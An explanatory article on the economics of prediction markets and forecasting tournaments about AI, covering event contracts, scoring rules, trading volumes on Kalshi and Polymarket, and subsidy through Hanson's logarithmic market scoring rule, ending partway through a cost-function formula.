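# How prediction markets and forecasting tournaments on AI risk are funded and subsidised

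## Contracts, scores and the money behind a forecast

Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments both combine many people's judgments about the future into a probability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and the price serves as the forecast. In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities directly, and an organiser scores them after the event. Both now cover questions about artificial intelligence, from which model will be best next month to how likely a catastrophe is. Answering these questions well can take days of reading and modelling, and someone has to pay for that time.

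### One trade

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the event is that an AI model scores at least 90% on a named mathematics test by the end of June. One trader thinks this fairly likely and offers 30 cents for a contract that pays on Yes. Another doubts it and puts up 70 cents for the contract that pays on No. The exchange holds the combined dollar and pays it to whichever trader is right. If a model reaches 90% by the deadline, the first trader gains 70 cents. Otherwise, the second gains 30 cents.

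Kalshi got a US federal licence to run a prediction market in 2020. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) explains that when a Kalshi trader offers to buy Yes at 30 cents, everyone else can buy No at 70 cents. Polymarket, a larger rival that settles its trades on a blockchain, turns each dollar that a Yes buyer and a No buyer put up between them into one Yes token and one No token.

A contract's payout comes entirely from the two traders' stakes. Before fees, Kalshi is therefore a zero-sum market whose participants "simply swap money", as Bürgi and colleagues put it. Unless somebody adds money from outside, a forecaster who spends a week on research can recover the cost only from traders who turn out to be wrong.

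### Reading the price as a probability

A contract that pays $1 if an event happens is worth 40 cents on average when the event has a 40% chance. If the contract trades at 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks the chance is below 30% expects to gain by selling it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until the two balance.

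Whether the market price matches traders' average belief depends on how much each trader stakes. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. Such a trader, with wealth y and belief q, buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts at price π. With $1,000, a belief of 40% and a price of 30 cents, the trader buys about 476 contracts at a cost of $143. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales balance when the price equals the mean belief, provided that rich and poor traders hold similar views. They also found that under other common assumptions about risk, and with moderately spread beliefs, the price usually stayed within a percentage point of the mean.

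The economist Charles Manski had reached a less encouraging result by assuming that traders do not mind risk and stake everything they have. Under those assumptions, a price p is consistent with any mean belief between p² and 2p − p², so a 30-cent contract could reflect a mean belief anywhere from 9% to 51%. Few people bet like this, but the calculation shows that reading a price as a probability depends on assumptions about the people trading.

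In practice there are several reasons for caution:

- **Money counts, not heads.** If wealthy traders lean one way, the price leans with them. That helps accuracy if they got rich by forecasting well, and otherwise it may not.
- **Cheap contracts tend to cost too much.** In Kalshi's records from 2021 to April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40%. Many questions about AI catastrophe sit in exactly this price range.
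- **Some buyers want protection.** They will pay more than the odds justify, which lifts the price above the probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz left such buyers out of their model.
- **Waiting costs money.** A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, whatever its chances.
- **The wording may differ from the worry.** Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, warned that a price may reflect short-term sentiment or the way someone wrote the contract.

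Prices can still be useful. On Kalshi, events with higher prices were generally more likely to happen, and errors shrank as closing time approached. But reliability varies, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that pooling different topics can hide large differences in how well prices match outcomes.

### Order books, market makers and fees

Most trades start with an offer that one trader posts, and the order book lists the offers still open. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example in which the highest bid for Yes is 71 cents and the lowest ask is 74, so someone who wants to buy immediately pays 74. The 3-cent gap is the spread, which a single "market price" doesn't show. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains that the site normally displays the midpoint, so a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 appear as 37%, even if nobody has traded at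 that price.

Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much. If sellers offer only 500 contracts at 10 cents and the next 500 at 12, a buyer of 1,000 pays 11 cents on average. In a market with few open orders, even a small trade can shift the apparent probability by several points.

A market maker is a trader or program that stands ready both to buy and to sell. It earns the spread between its two prices but risks losing money to informed traders, whose estimates are better than the price. Some exchanges pay for this service. One Kalshi programme gives its members incentives and requires them to quote both sides continuously, within a maximum spread and above a minimum size. Without a market maker, a new market can stay empty because traders avoid markets where there is no one to trade with. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues,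 2020) describes the economist Robin Hanson's remedy, an automated market maker with a limit on its possible loss. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

The exchange earns its income from fees. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged the trader who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. That is 1.47 cents on a 30-cent contract. If 10,000 such contracts change hands, Kalshi collects $147, which has to cover writing the question and ruling on its outcome.

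### Resolution, and what one can ask about AI

The resolution is the ruling that decides who gets the dollar. According to Kalshi, each contract's terms name the rules and the source of information, and the exchange applies them after the contract closes. If the data never appear, Kalshi's rules let it split the dollar between the two sides as it considers fair.

Some AI questions fit this scheme much more easily than others. A benchmark threshold, like the mathematics test above, is simple because the exchange can settle the contract from a published score, though the score may measure the wrong thing. Another question might be whether official statistics will show fewer than a stated number of customer-service workers in 2028. Those statistics are reliable, but they are published late, and AI may not be the cause of a fall in the number.

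Contracts on serious incidents are harder to settle. A contract might pay if an AI agent breaks into a computer network and causes $100 million of damage before 2028, but the exchange then needs a rule on who estimates the damage and what counts as the agent's own act. The company involved may also not disclose the incident. Contracts on a catastrophe, such as ten million deaths from an AI system by 2040, have a bigger problem than their wording, because a trader who correctly bets on Yes may have no working exchange to collect from, or no use for the money.

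### Real money, play money and no money

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. The platforms' underlying systems differ, but on either one a person with better estimates can make a living if enough people are willing to bet against them.

Manifold runs prediction markets in mana, a play currency that users cannot convert into dollars. Each new user receives 500 mana. Users write their own questions, which suits unusual or narrow topics in AI. Their reward is their reputation among other forecasters, and the essay *Play Money And Reputation Systems* calls play money "a reputation system in disguise".

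Metaculus users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a forecast, and each user receives a score after the question resolves. Because there is no market, users don't need a counterparty, and a question can get a forecast even if everyone agrees. But there are also no losing stakes from which to pay the best forecasters.

The evidence that real money produces the most accurate forecasts is weaker than the platforms' advertising suggests. In a study published by the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus found too few shared questions to compare the real-money sites with Manifold and Metaculus. On Kalshi and Polymarket, more trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more.

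### Scoring a stated probability

Forecasting tournaments without a market price use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. For example, a rule could penalise forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports it expects a penalty of 0.42. Reporting 100% instead cuts the expected penalty to 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

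The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared distance between it and the outcome, (Y − q)², where q is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. For someone who believes the probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so reporting 70% minimises it. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

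The table shows both rules for a forecaster who believes in 70% and considers reporting something else.

| Reported | Brier if Yes / No | Brier, expected | Log if Yes / No | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 / −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 / −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 / −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 / 1 | 0.30 | 0 / −∞ | −∞ |

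The last row matters for rare disasters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* confirms that under the logarithmic rule behind the site's own scores, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The Brier score penalises errors near 0% and 100% much less. If the true chance of an accident is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, the expected penalty for the error is about 0.00008 Brier points, against 0.014 on the logarithmic scale. A funder who pays by Brier score therefore gives forecasters very little financial incentive to forecast unlikely catastrophes accurately.

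Either rule can set a forecaster's pay directly. But a contest prize for first place rewards beating the other forecasters, which is different from rewarding honest forecasts.

### Four sources of money

On an ordinary exchange, the money comes from traders who lose. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) reports that professionals take most of the profits there. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the gains. The losers get excitement and a chance of winning in return, and where they bet determines which questions attract skilled forecasters. Asterisk reports that sports make up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and its study found only about $25 million of trading on AI questions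 across Kalshi and Polymarket. Trading on the 2026 US elections reached $2.7 billion, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). If nobody bets for fun, trading may stop altogether, because under the no-trade theorem, traders who only seek profit should take an offer to bet as a sign that the other side knows something.

**Hedgers** accept an expected loss to buy contracts that pay out when they would otherwise be worse off. For example, a translation agency might buy 10,000 contracts at 30 cents each that pay $1 each if official figures show translators' employment falling below some level. If the agency thinks the chance of this is 25%, it pays $3,000 for an expected payout of $2,500, so the protection has an expected cost of $500. If employment does fall below that level, the agency receives $10,000. It also carries basis risk, the risk that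 the hedge does not pay when the real loss occurs. National employment might hold up while the agency's own clients leave. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, counts hedging among the functions of these markets in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

**Sponsors** want information. A sponsor adds a subsidy to a market or contest and expects to lose that money. The subsidy can fund an automated market maker, reward people for posting orders, or be paid out as prizes and fees. In return, the sponsor gets an estimate on a question it chooses, even if bettors wouldn't find the question entertaining. If the forecast is public, everyone else gets it free.

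**Investors** cover a platform's losses while it grows. Built In's *What Is Kalshi?* puts Kalshi's known funding at $1.6 billion by December 2025. These investors get shares in a company that earns fees on trading, so it can prosper without producing any useful forecasts about AI.

Paying for a platform buys software, a licence, compliance staff and people to settle outcomes, while paying for a forecast buys somebody's effort on one question. In its early history, Kalshi had an example of paying for the platform but not the forecast. When it opened in 2021, it listed weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the sort that experts had asked for, and trading averaged $8,000 per market. According to Asterisk, a contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December, which resolved Yes, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit.

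## Why unsponsored markets rarely price AI questions well

Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts had a licensed exchange, sensible questions and public data behind them, but they lacked people willing to lose money on them. Economists had explained about forty years earlier why a prediction market needs such people.

### Research needs somebody to lose

Suppose an analyst spends $20,000 worth of time on whether an AI company will release its next model by June. The contract trades at 30 cents, and the analyst concludes that the chance is 35%. The expected gain is 5 cents per contract, all of which has to come from the traders on the other side, so the analyst has to buy 400,000 contracts at 30 cents to recover the cost. A fee of 1.47 cents per contract, which Kalshi charged at this price in its early years, raises the number to about 567,000. Before fees, research pays only if N(q − p) is greater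 than C, where N is the number of contracts on offer at price p, q is the analyst's probability and C is the cost of the work.

Few markets are big enough to reward careful analysis. Bürgi and colleagues excluded Kalshi contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and the median remaining contract still attracted only $8,982, counting both sides. Even an analyst who took one side of every trade in it, with a 5-cent edge, would have made only about $450.

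Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that market prices have to stay somewhat wrong, by enough to pay the people who correct them. If prices already reflected everything research could discover, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do the research that makes prices accurate. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices can stay somewhat wrong because some trading has nothing to do with information, which keeps the price from revealing everything informed traders know.

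Two years later, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem, which explains why that other trading is so important. Suppose everyone thinks a lab has a 40% chance of releasing a model by June. Anna hears some news and offers to buy Yes at 50 cents. Ben, who has heard nothing, would have sold at that price a minute earlier. But he can infer from the offer that Anna's news puts the chance above 50%, and if he trusts her judgment he should refuse. If he accepts anyway, Anna should suspect that he has news making a release less likely, so each one's willingness to trade gives the other a reason not to.

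The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, interpret evidence in the same way, already hold the risks they want, and all know that everyone else is rational. Real people violate all of these assumptions, and the violation is unusually large on AI, where well-informed people look at the same evidence and disagree about progress by decades. So some people will bet on AI even if no gamblers take part. But disagreement is an unreliable source of income for traders, because both sides expect to win, one of them is wrong, and people who keep losing tend to stop.

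### Savers, gamblers and informed traders

In *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish sorted traders into savers, who want to build wealth; gamblers, who want excitement; and "sharps", who are well informed. They argued that prediction markets appeal neither to the savers who fill stock markets nor to the gamblers who fill sports betting, so sharps have nobody to profit from and stay away too.

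Whitaker and Mazlish's point about savers has held up best. People with diversified shares can expect to gain over the long run because companies make profits, whereas event contracts only move money between traders. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed their essay in *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), one of his readers objected that people usually buy shares from other investors, so the company receives none of the money. Another reader answered that shareholders as a group still collect dividends and buybacks from companies, while prediction market traders as a group collect nothing from outside. That seems right to me as a matter of accounting, whoever sells the shares. An exchange can pay interest on stakes, but as Whitaker and Mazlish noted, savers would still have no reason to prefer it to an ordinary savings product.

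Gamblers like bets that finish soon. In late March 2024, bettors had put £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a single match in progress at the Napoli Cup, a tournament with no players from the world's top 86. Even in the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading up to the vote came in its last week.

The argument is that informed traders stay away mostly because the markets are too small. A 1% edge on a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, and a 10% edge on a $50 million market is worth $5 million, so a trading firm will choose the bigger market even though its prices are more accurate. In a small market, a contract might trade at 50 cents when an expert thinks it is worth 60, but buying just $100 worth could move the price to 60. When the essay came out, only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 of volume.

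Whitaker and Mazlish disagreed with enthusiasts who blamed the law for the scarcity of prediction markets. They pointed to Britain, where betting on elections was legal but the exchange Betfair still listed only a few dozen markets outside sport. People had bet about £12 million there on the US presidential race, roughly as much as on one cricket match. Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that markets on a wide range of important topics would need subsidies, and doubted that many such subsidies would be worth paying.

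Gelman added that casual bettors rely on informed traders to keep prices roughly fair, and that anyone who bets at a fair price doesn't lose much. In elections, casual bettors can also read the polling averages for free, so professionals have little to exploit. The same could be true of a contract about which AI model leads a public leaderboard, because anyone can check the leaderboard.

### Weather and volatility contracts are zero-sum too

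Four days after the essay appeared, My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"* (2024) argued that contracts on the weather and on stock-market volatility trade heavily, even though they are also zero-sum and attract no savers. If the essay's reasoning were correct, these markets shouldn't exist.

Whitaker and Mazlish had already partly answered this point. Options and currency contracts are zero-sum in dollars, but many of their buyers are hedgers. An energy company that sells less gas in a warm winter has a reason to buy a weather contract even at a bad price. They said the rest of the trading in options is often gambling, which would explain why contracts that expire the same day are so popular. So I don't think the reply was right to describe these markets as informed traders playing against each other, since some of the traders have other reasons to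 pay for a contract.

The reply's historical evidence was stronger. Contracts on the VIX, an index of expected US stock market volatility, took five or six years after listing to attract significant trading. Inflation-linked US government bonds seemingly didn't exist until the Treasury introduced them in 1997, and they then became hugely popular. The US Department of Agriculture created both a rainfall-based crop insurance and the measurements it depends on. A lack of trading today is therefore weak evidence that nobody will ever want a contract. But these cases involved either years of patience or a government willing to go first, and an exchange that relies on each month's fees to operate has neither.

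### Then the gamblers arrived

The prediction about gamblers was wrong. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) puts trading on prediction markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on pace for $325 billion in 2026. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports $19.46 billion in trading in a single week of September 2026, 80.5% of it on Kalshi. The Roosevelt Institute counted $24.2 billion in trading on Kalshi and Polymarket together in all of April 2026, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier.

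These totals overstate the money involved. Akey and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and put their volume at $67 billion. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, added up what buyers paid in the same dataset and got $24.6 billion. Part of the gap probably comes from counting a one-cent contract as a full dollar. Even by the lower figure, these markets are now popular.

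The commentator Richard Hanania, once a strong believer in prediction markets, wrote in 2026 that the 2024 essay had changed his mind even though events had disproved its main thesis. He argued that Whitaker and Mazlish wrongly assumed the topics would be too slow and obscure for gamblers. Once a new US administration let the exchanges operate freely, he wrote, the exchanges could list an endless supply of questions that resolve quickly, and many people turned out to enjoy betting on random things other than sport.

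But he thought they were right about the questions that matter. A question such as which economic system produces more growth mainly interests thoughtful people, who have better uses for their money than betting against each other in a zero-sum market that pays out years later. He expects the best forecasters to be running hedge funds. He suggests combining prizes with prestige, perhaps at a university centre, and expects this would need heavy subsidy.

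Some of his readers disagreed. One wrote that anyone truly good at forecasting can make millions of dollars on these exchanges, and that most pundits don't because they aren't good at it. That may be true for elections and sport, where there is enough money to win, but it doesn't apply to a question that hardly anyone trades.

Trading is also very uneven. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the largest 1% of events in Polymarket's records held 64% of the volume. According to Bartlett and O'Hara's *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi lists more than 7 million markets, but software generates 87% of them as parlays, which bundle several bets into one. The number of markets is therefore a poor guide to how many subjects get a serious price.

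### How much of the trading is useful

Dan Schwarz's study for Asterisk is the most direct test of whether gambling also produces useful forecasts. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting. He therefore has a commercial interest in finding that markets fall short, though he describes himself as a long-standing optimist about them.

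He took every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, plus some older Kalshi markets for comparison, about 194,000 in all. He removed the categories he considered never useful, including sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment, weather, share prices and bets on what someone will say. That left 13,500. His company's AI tools sorted these by the kind of benefit they might offer, and he adjusted the criteria until he was satisfied. The final set had 6,797 markets, of which 5,703 had resolved.

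The result depends on what Schwarz considers useful. He leaves out election results because he can't see who would act differently if the probability were 45% rather than 41%. He also leaves out company earnings, though he admits they could be useful in theory. There is some evidence that they are. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the finance researcher Roberto Gómez-Cram reports that markets correctly predicted 78% of earnings outcomes one day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. A broader definition would have counted more trading as useful, though probably not more trading on AI safety.

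Sports dominated Kalshi, and over 80% of Polymarket's volume was on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. The useful markets broke down as follows.

| What the market could help with | Markets | Volume | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching risks such as wars and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Mostly geopolitics; median market $82,000 |
| Forecasting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $288 million on a US government shutdown |
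| Interpreting economic news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% on US interest rates |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds on the Epstein files |
| New information about AI | Some dozens | $25 million | Which lab has the top model on a given date |

In unsponsored markets, gamblers do sometimes pay for forecasts that other people need, when the subject is already in the headlines. Schwarz thought that the war contracts worked, with 199 of them resolving daily or weekly, and that energy traders and shipping companies had obvious uses for them. He also valued 196 markets on tariffs, which drew $144 million. The AI contracts drew less than half a percent of what the other categories in the table did.

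The gambling boom has not spread to the useful markets. Their volume peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and fell to about $466 million by early 2026, while total volume on the exchanges grew many times over. The median useful market's volume fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Schwarz thinks bettors may still move on to serious questions in time, since he and his predecessors at Google used entertaining markets to draw people in.

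To see whether more trading makes prices more accurate, he compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled with the eventual outcome. Because some questions are harder than others, he compared similar markets on the same exchange. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. This was true on both exchanges and for both useful and useless questions. In shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship. He suggests that popular short markets may attract many uninformed bettors before experts arrive, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may account for the volume.

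Bürgi and colleagues got a similar result for each contract's last traded price before closing. When they divided Kalshi's contracts into five groups by volume, prices were biased in all five. The bias was largest in the group with the least trading, but among the other four, it didn't shrink as volume rose.

Trading volume and accuracy are correlated, possibly because both follow public attention. If volume does improve accuracy, that is a problem for AI forecasting, because trading would help most on long-running questions, which gamblers avoid. Prices are also less reliable far from the deadline. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, prices more than a month before closing were too close to 50% on average across the subjects studied. If the study's average correction applied to an AI contract, a price of 10 cents would correspond to a probability of about 5%. The study has no separate category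 for AI, so this is only a rough guide.

### Who pays, and for what kind of skill

Trade records show how the losses reach informed traders. Bürgi and colleagues analysed 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 12,403 events, separating makers, who post an offer and wait, from takers, who accept one. After fees, the average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers.

Both sides can lose on average in a zero-sum market because these averages give every contract equal weight, however much it cost. Suppose a 5-cent Yes contract wins 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average, and the person who paid 95 cents for No gains about 2%. The average of the two returns is −19%, even though one side gains the same 2 cents that the other loses. In Kalshi's records, takers bought most of the very cheap contracts, and makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

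Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that, as expected, private information mattered more in contracts about one company or person than in contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or a share index. One example was a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members of the fraternity bought No while the Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30.

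Makers on Kalshi stayed in markets where other people knew the answer, although standard theory predicts that they will leave. They earned 1.91 cents per contract on companies and individuals, against 0.82 cents on the broad contracts, because other takers consistently paid too much for Yes, which more than covered the makers' losses to insiders. Makers won on 63.4% of the company and individual contracts, making 16.34 cents when they won and losing 23.13 cents when they lost.

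Grossman and Stiglitz's argument requires this arrangement, and here it works at scale without a sponsor. AI contracts often concern a single company too, so the same could happen in AI markets if enough optimists traded. But in this research, a trader can count as informed after a week of careful analysis or after overhearing a remark at a party, and the remark takes much less effort to obtain.

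Traders lose large sums in the markets that attract gamblers. The Roosevelt Institute examined more than 400 million Kalshi trades, up to May 2026, and estimated that takers, who accept offers posted by others, had lost $583.5 million, including $371.6 million on sports. It treats takers as ordinary users, which is only an approximation because professionals also accept offers when the price is good.

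Around 69% of Polymarket traders had also lost money since 2022, according to a paper by Charles Martineau, one of Akey's co-authors, cited in The Edge Singapore. An interview with the same research team, *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), gives the share who made money as about 40%, so the figure depends on the version or the method. Almost half of the two million accounts active since early 2025 had won or lost less than $10.

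Akey and colleagues found that the winners mostly posted offers, while the losers accepted them. Posting offers did not guarantee a profit, however, since according to the interview the traders who lost the most also did it. Success in one month only modestly predicted success in the next, and Akey and colleagues warn that even this may reflect which traders remained in the sample. They thought insider trading was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' gains.

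Researchers disagree about how much forecasting skill matters in prediction markets. Gómez-Cram and his colleagues studied 1.7 million accounts with $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that an informed minority, rather than the crowd, makes prices accurate. In research summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, usually because they traded after the price had moved. Both could be right, because a few people may make prices more accurate while most of the profit goes to whoever posts good offers early.

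Traders profit by trading quickly and often. Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* mentions one user who made $3 million in 2026 from more than a million trades on the Oscars. A trader who can do that has little reason to spend a month researching a question about AI safety.

### The AI contracts that people trade

Schwarz's figure of $25 million for AI looks too low as a total. A single Polymarket event, on which company would have the best AI model at the end of January 2026, reached $29.0 million, according to the tracking page Accrue. His filters may have removed contracts like these, or he may have counted money differently. A rough upper limit is the $260.2 million that buyers paid for all of Polymarket's technology contracts from November 2022 to March 2026, which is 1.1% of what they paid for all contracts in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's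 data.

The table gives the volumes of some recent AI contracts.

| Contract | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the best AI model, end of January 2026 | $29.0 million | Accrue |
| Release of a new OpenAI model | Nearly $10 million | The Information |
| Rental prices of AI chips, to July 2026 | $4.4 million on Kalshi, $285,000 on Polymarket | Fortune (2026) |
| When OpenAI will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) | $810,000 | Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* |
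| Whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025 | $358,000 | Struct |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public | $319,000 | Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* |

Trading volume also overstates how much people learn about AI from these markets. In one trade on the 2025 AGI contract, an account sold 1,750 Yes tokens for $1.75, while another sold the matching No tokens for about $1,750, so the trade's value differs about a thousandfold depending on which side one counts. In the January contest for the best model, about a quarter of the volume was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company whose chance of winning ended at zero.

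The "best model" contracts depend on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. According to DeFi Rate, traders bet on a named model on Kalshi and on the company behind it on Polymarket, so the two sites' prices are for different questions. If two models tied in the January event, the company whose name came first in the alphabet would win. Schwarz objects that AI experts don't regard Arena's votes as a credible measure, and that Kalshi's weekly version covers too short a period to inform any decision. He couldn't imagine a business choosing a supplier, or a policymaker choosing a regulation, based on these markets.

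Some newer contracts are better designed. One on Kalshi pays according to which company leads LiveBench's coding table on the morning of 31 December 2026. This benchmark's questions are regularly rewritten so that models can't memorise the answers. In August, traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese news service. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. It also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine of Kalshi's contracts would pay nothing.

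Anyone who believed the panel could have bought No on Anthropic at a little over 40 cents and expected to gain more than 20 cents per contract. The panel may have been wrong, but in a deep market a gap that large should attract people who are sure that one side is mistaken. Here traders had left the gap open, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had no bids at all.

The chip rental contracts cover something businesses need to know, since the price of computing power affects almost everyone who builds or uses AI. But the research firm Allium, whose figures Fortune reported, found that even two days before a contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final value. On Polymarket, only $125,000 in cash backed all the open positions in these contracts.

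Thin trading also reduces the profit an analyst can make from a better forecast. On Polymarket's page for Anthropic's valuation, the range from $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion showed a probability of 18%, but Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85. A researcher who correctly put the chance at 23% would have made an average of 2 cents per Yes contract, and less once their own buying raised the price.

### Which AI questions gambling pays for

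Gamblers will bet on an AI question if it resolves soon, involves companies that people already follow and has a public scoreboard. Questions about model rankings and release dates fit well because they recur every few weeks and people support AI companies a little like football teams.

Some of this money buys inside information. *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (Drew) describes several Polymarket users who bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. According to Asterisk, OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. If insiders placed such bets, they made the price more accurate, but the public learned only what the company was going to announce a few days later.

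Questions about AI risk mostly lack these attractions. Suppose a safety researcher has a 5-cent edge and, optimistically, can trade a tenth of a market's volume without moving the price. Counting each dollar of volume as one contract, the researcher would earn about $145,000 on the January contest for the best model and about $4,000 on the contract on when OpenAI will achieve AGI, possibly after several years. Even if every AI contract in Schwarz's count had been as profitable for makers as Kalshi's contracts on companies and individuals, makers together would have earned less than half a million dollars in more than two years, hardly enough to pay for a small research team.

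Exchanges also choose questions that are easy to settle and fun to bet on, which makes the wording less useful. The 2025 AGI contract paid if OpenAI announced that it had created AGI, which depended on what the company wanted to say as well as on what it had built. A regulator would rather know how often AI agents will cause serious security breaches under one rule compared with another, or whether a safety test will still work on models two years from now. Those questions don't attract fans or produce weekly results, and some take years to settle.

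News coverage could change this for particular topics. A major AI accident would probably attract heavy betting on what happens next, as the 2026 Iran war did for contracts on ceasefires and strikes. But Schwarz found that a story has to be large before it attracts enough traders for a useful price, so these markets can help track a known danger but are poor at revealing a new one. Anyone who wants a probability before an accident happens will usually have to pay for the forecast.

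## Subsidy through an automated market maker

An automated market maker lets a sponsor pay traders through the market. Anyone with information that the current price doesn't reflect can expect to profit by trading with the market maker, and the sponsor knows the most it can lose before trading begins. The subsidy avoids the problem described by the no-trade theorem because traders' profits can come from the sponsor instead of other traders' mistakes.

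### Paying each trader for the improvement

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) built an automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), from the logarithmic score. A sponsor who pays ten forecasters by their scores pays ten times, even if they all give the same answer. The LMSR instead keeps one public forecast that anyone can change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one.

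The sponsor chooses a dollar amount, b, that sets the size of the payments. A trader who moves the probability of Yes from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if the answer is Yes, and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is No. The payment is negative if the trader moved the probability away from the correct answer, so that trader loses money.

Suppose b is $10,000 and the forecast starts at 50%. Anna moves it to 60%, and Ben later moves it to 80%. If the answer is Yes, Anna gains $1,823 and Ben gains $2,877. The sponsor pays $4,700 in total, the same as if one person had moved the forecast from 50% to 80%. If the answer is No, Anna loses $2,231, Ben loses $6,931 and the sponsor keeps both sums. For a given outcome, the amount the sponsor pays or keeps depends only on the first and last forecasts, not on the number of trades between them.

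This also means the sponsor doesn't pay for mistakes that other traders correct. If Carl pushes the forecast from 50% to 90% for no good reason and Dana moves it back, the sponsor pays nothing. Dana's reward comes entirely from Carl and averages $5,108 if 50% is right. So gamblers still help to pay for research when they trade. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes the rule as a market maker when many people trade and a simple scoring rule when few do.

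### The same rule in shares

Traders usually see this as a market in shares that pay $1 each. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, a paper they first presented in 2007, express it as a cost function, which gives the total that traders have paid so far:

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

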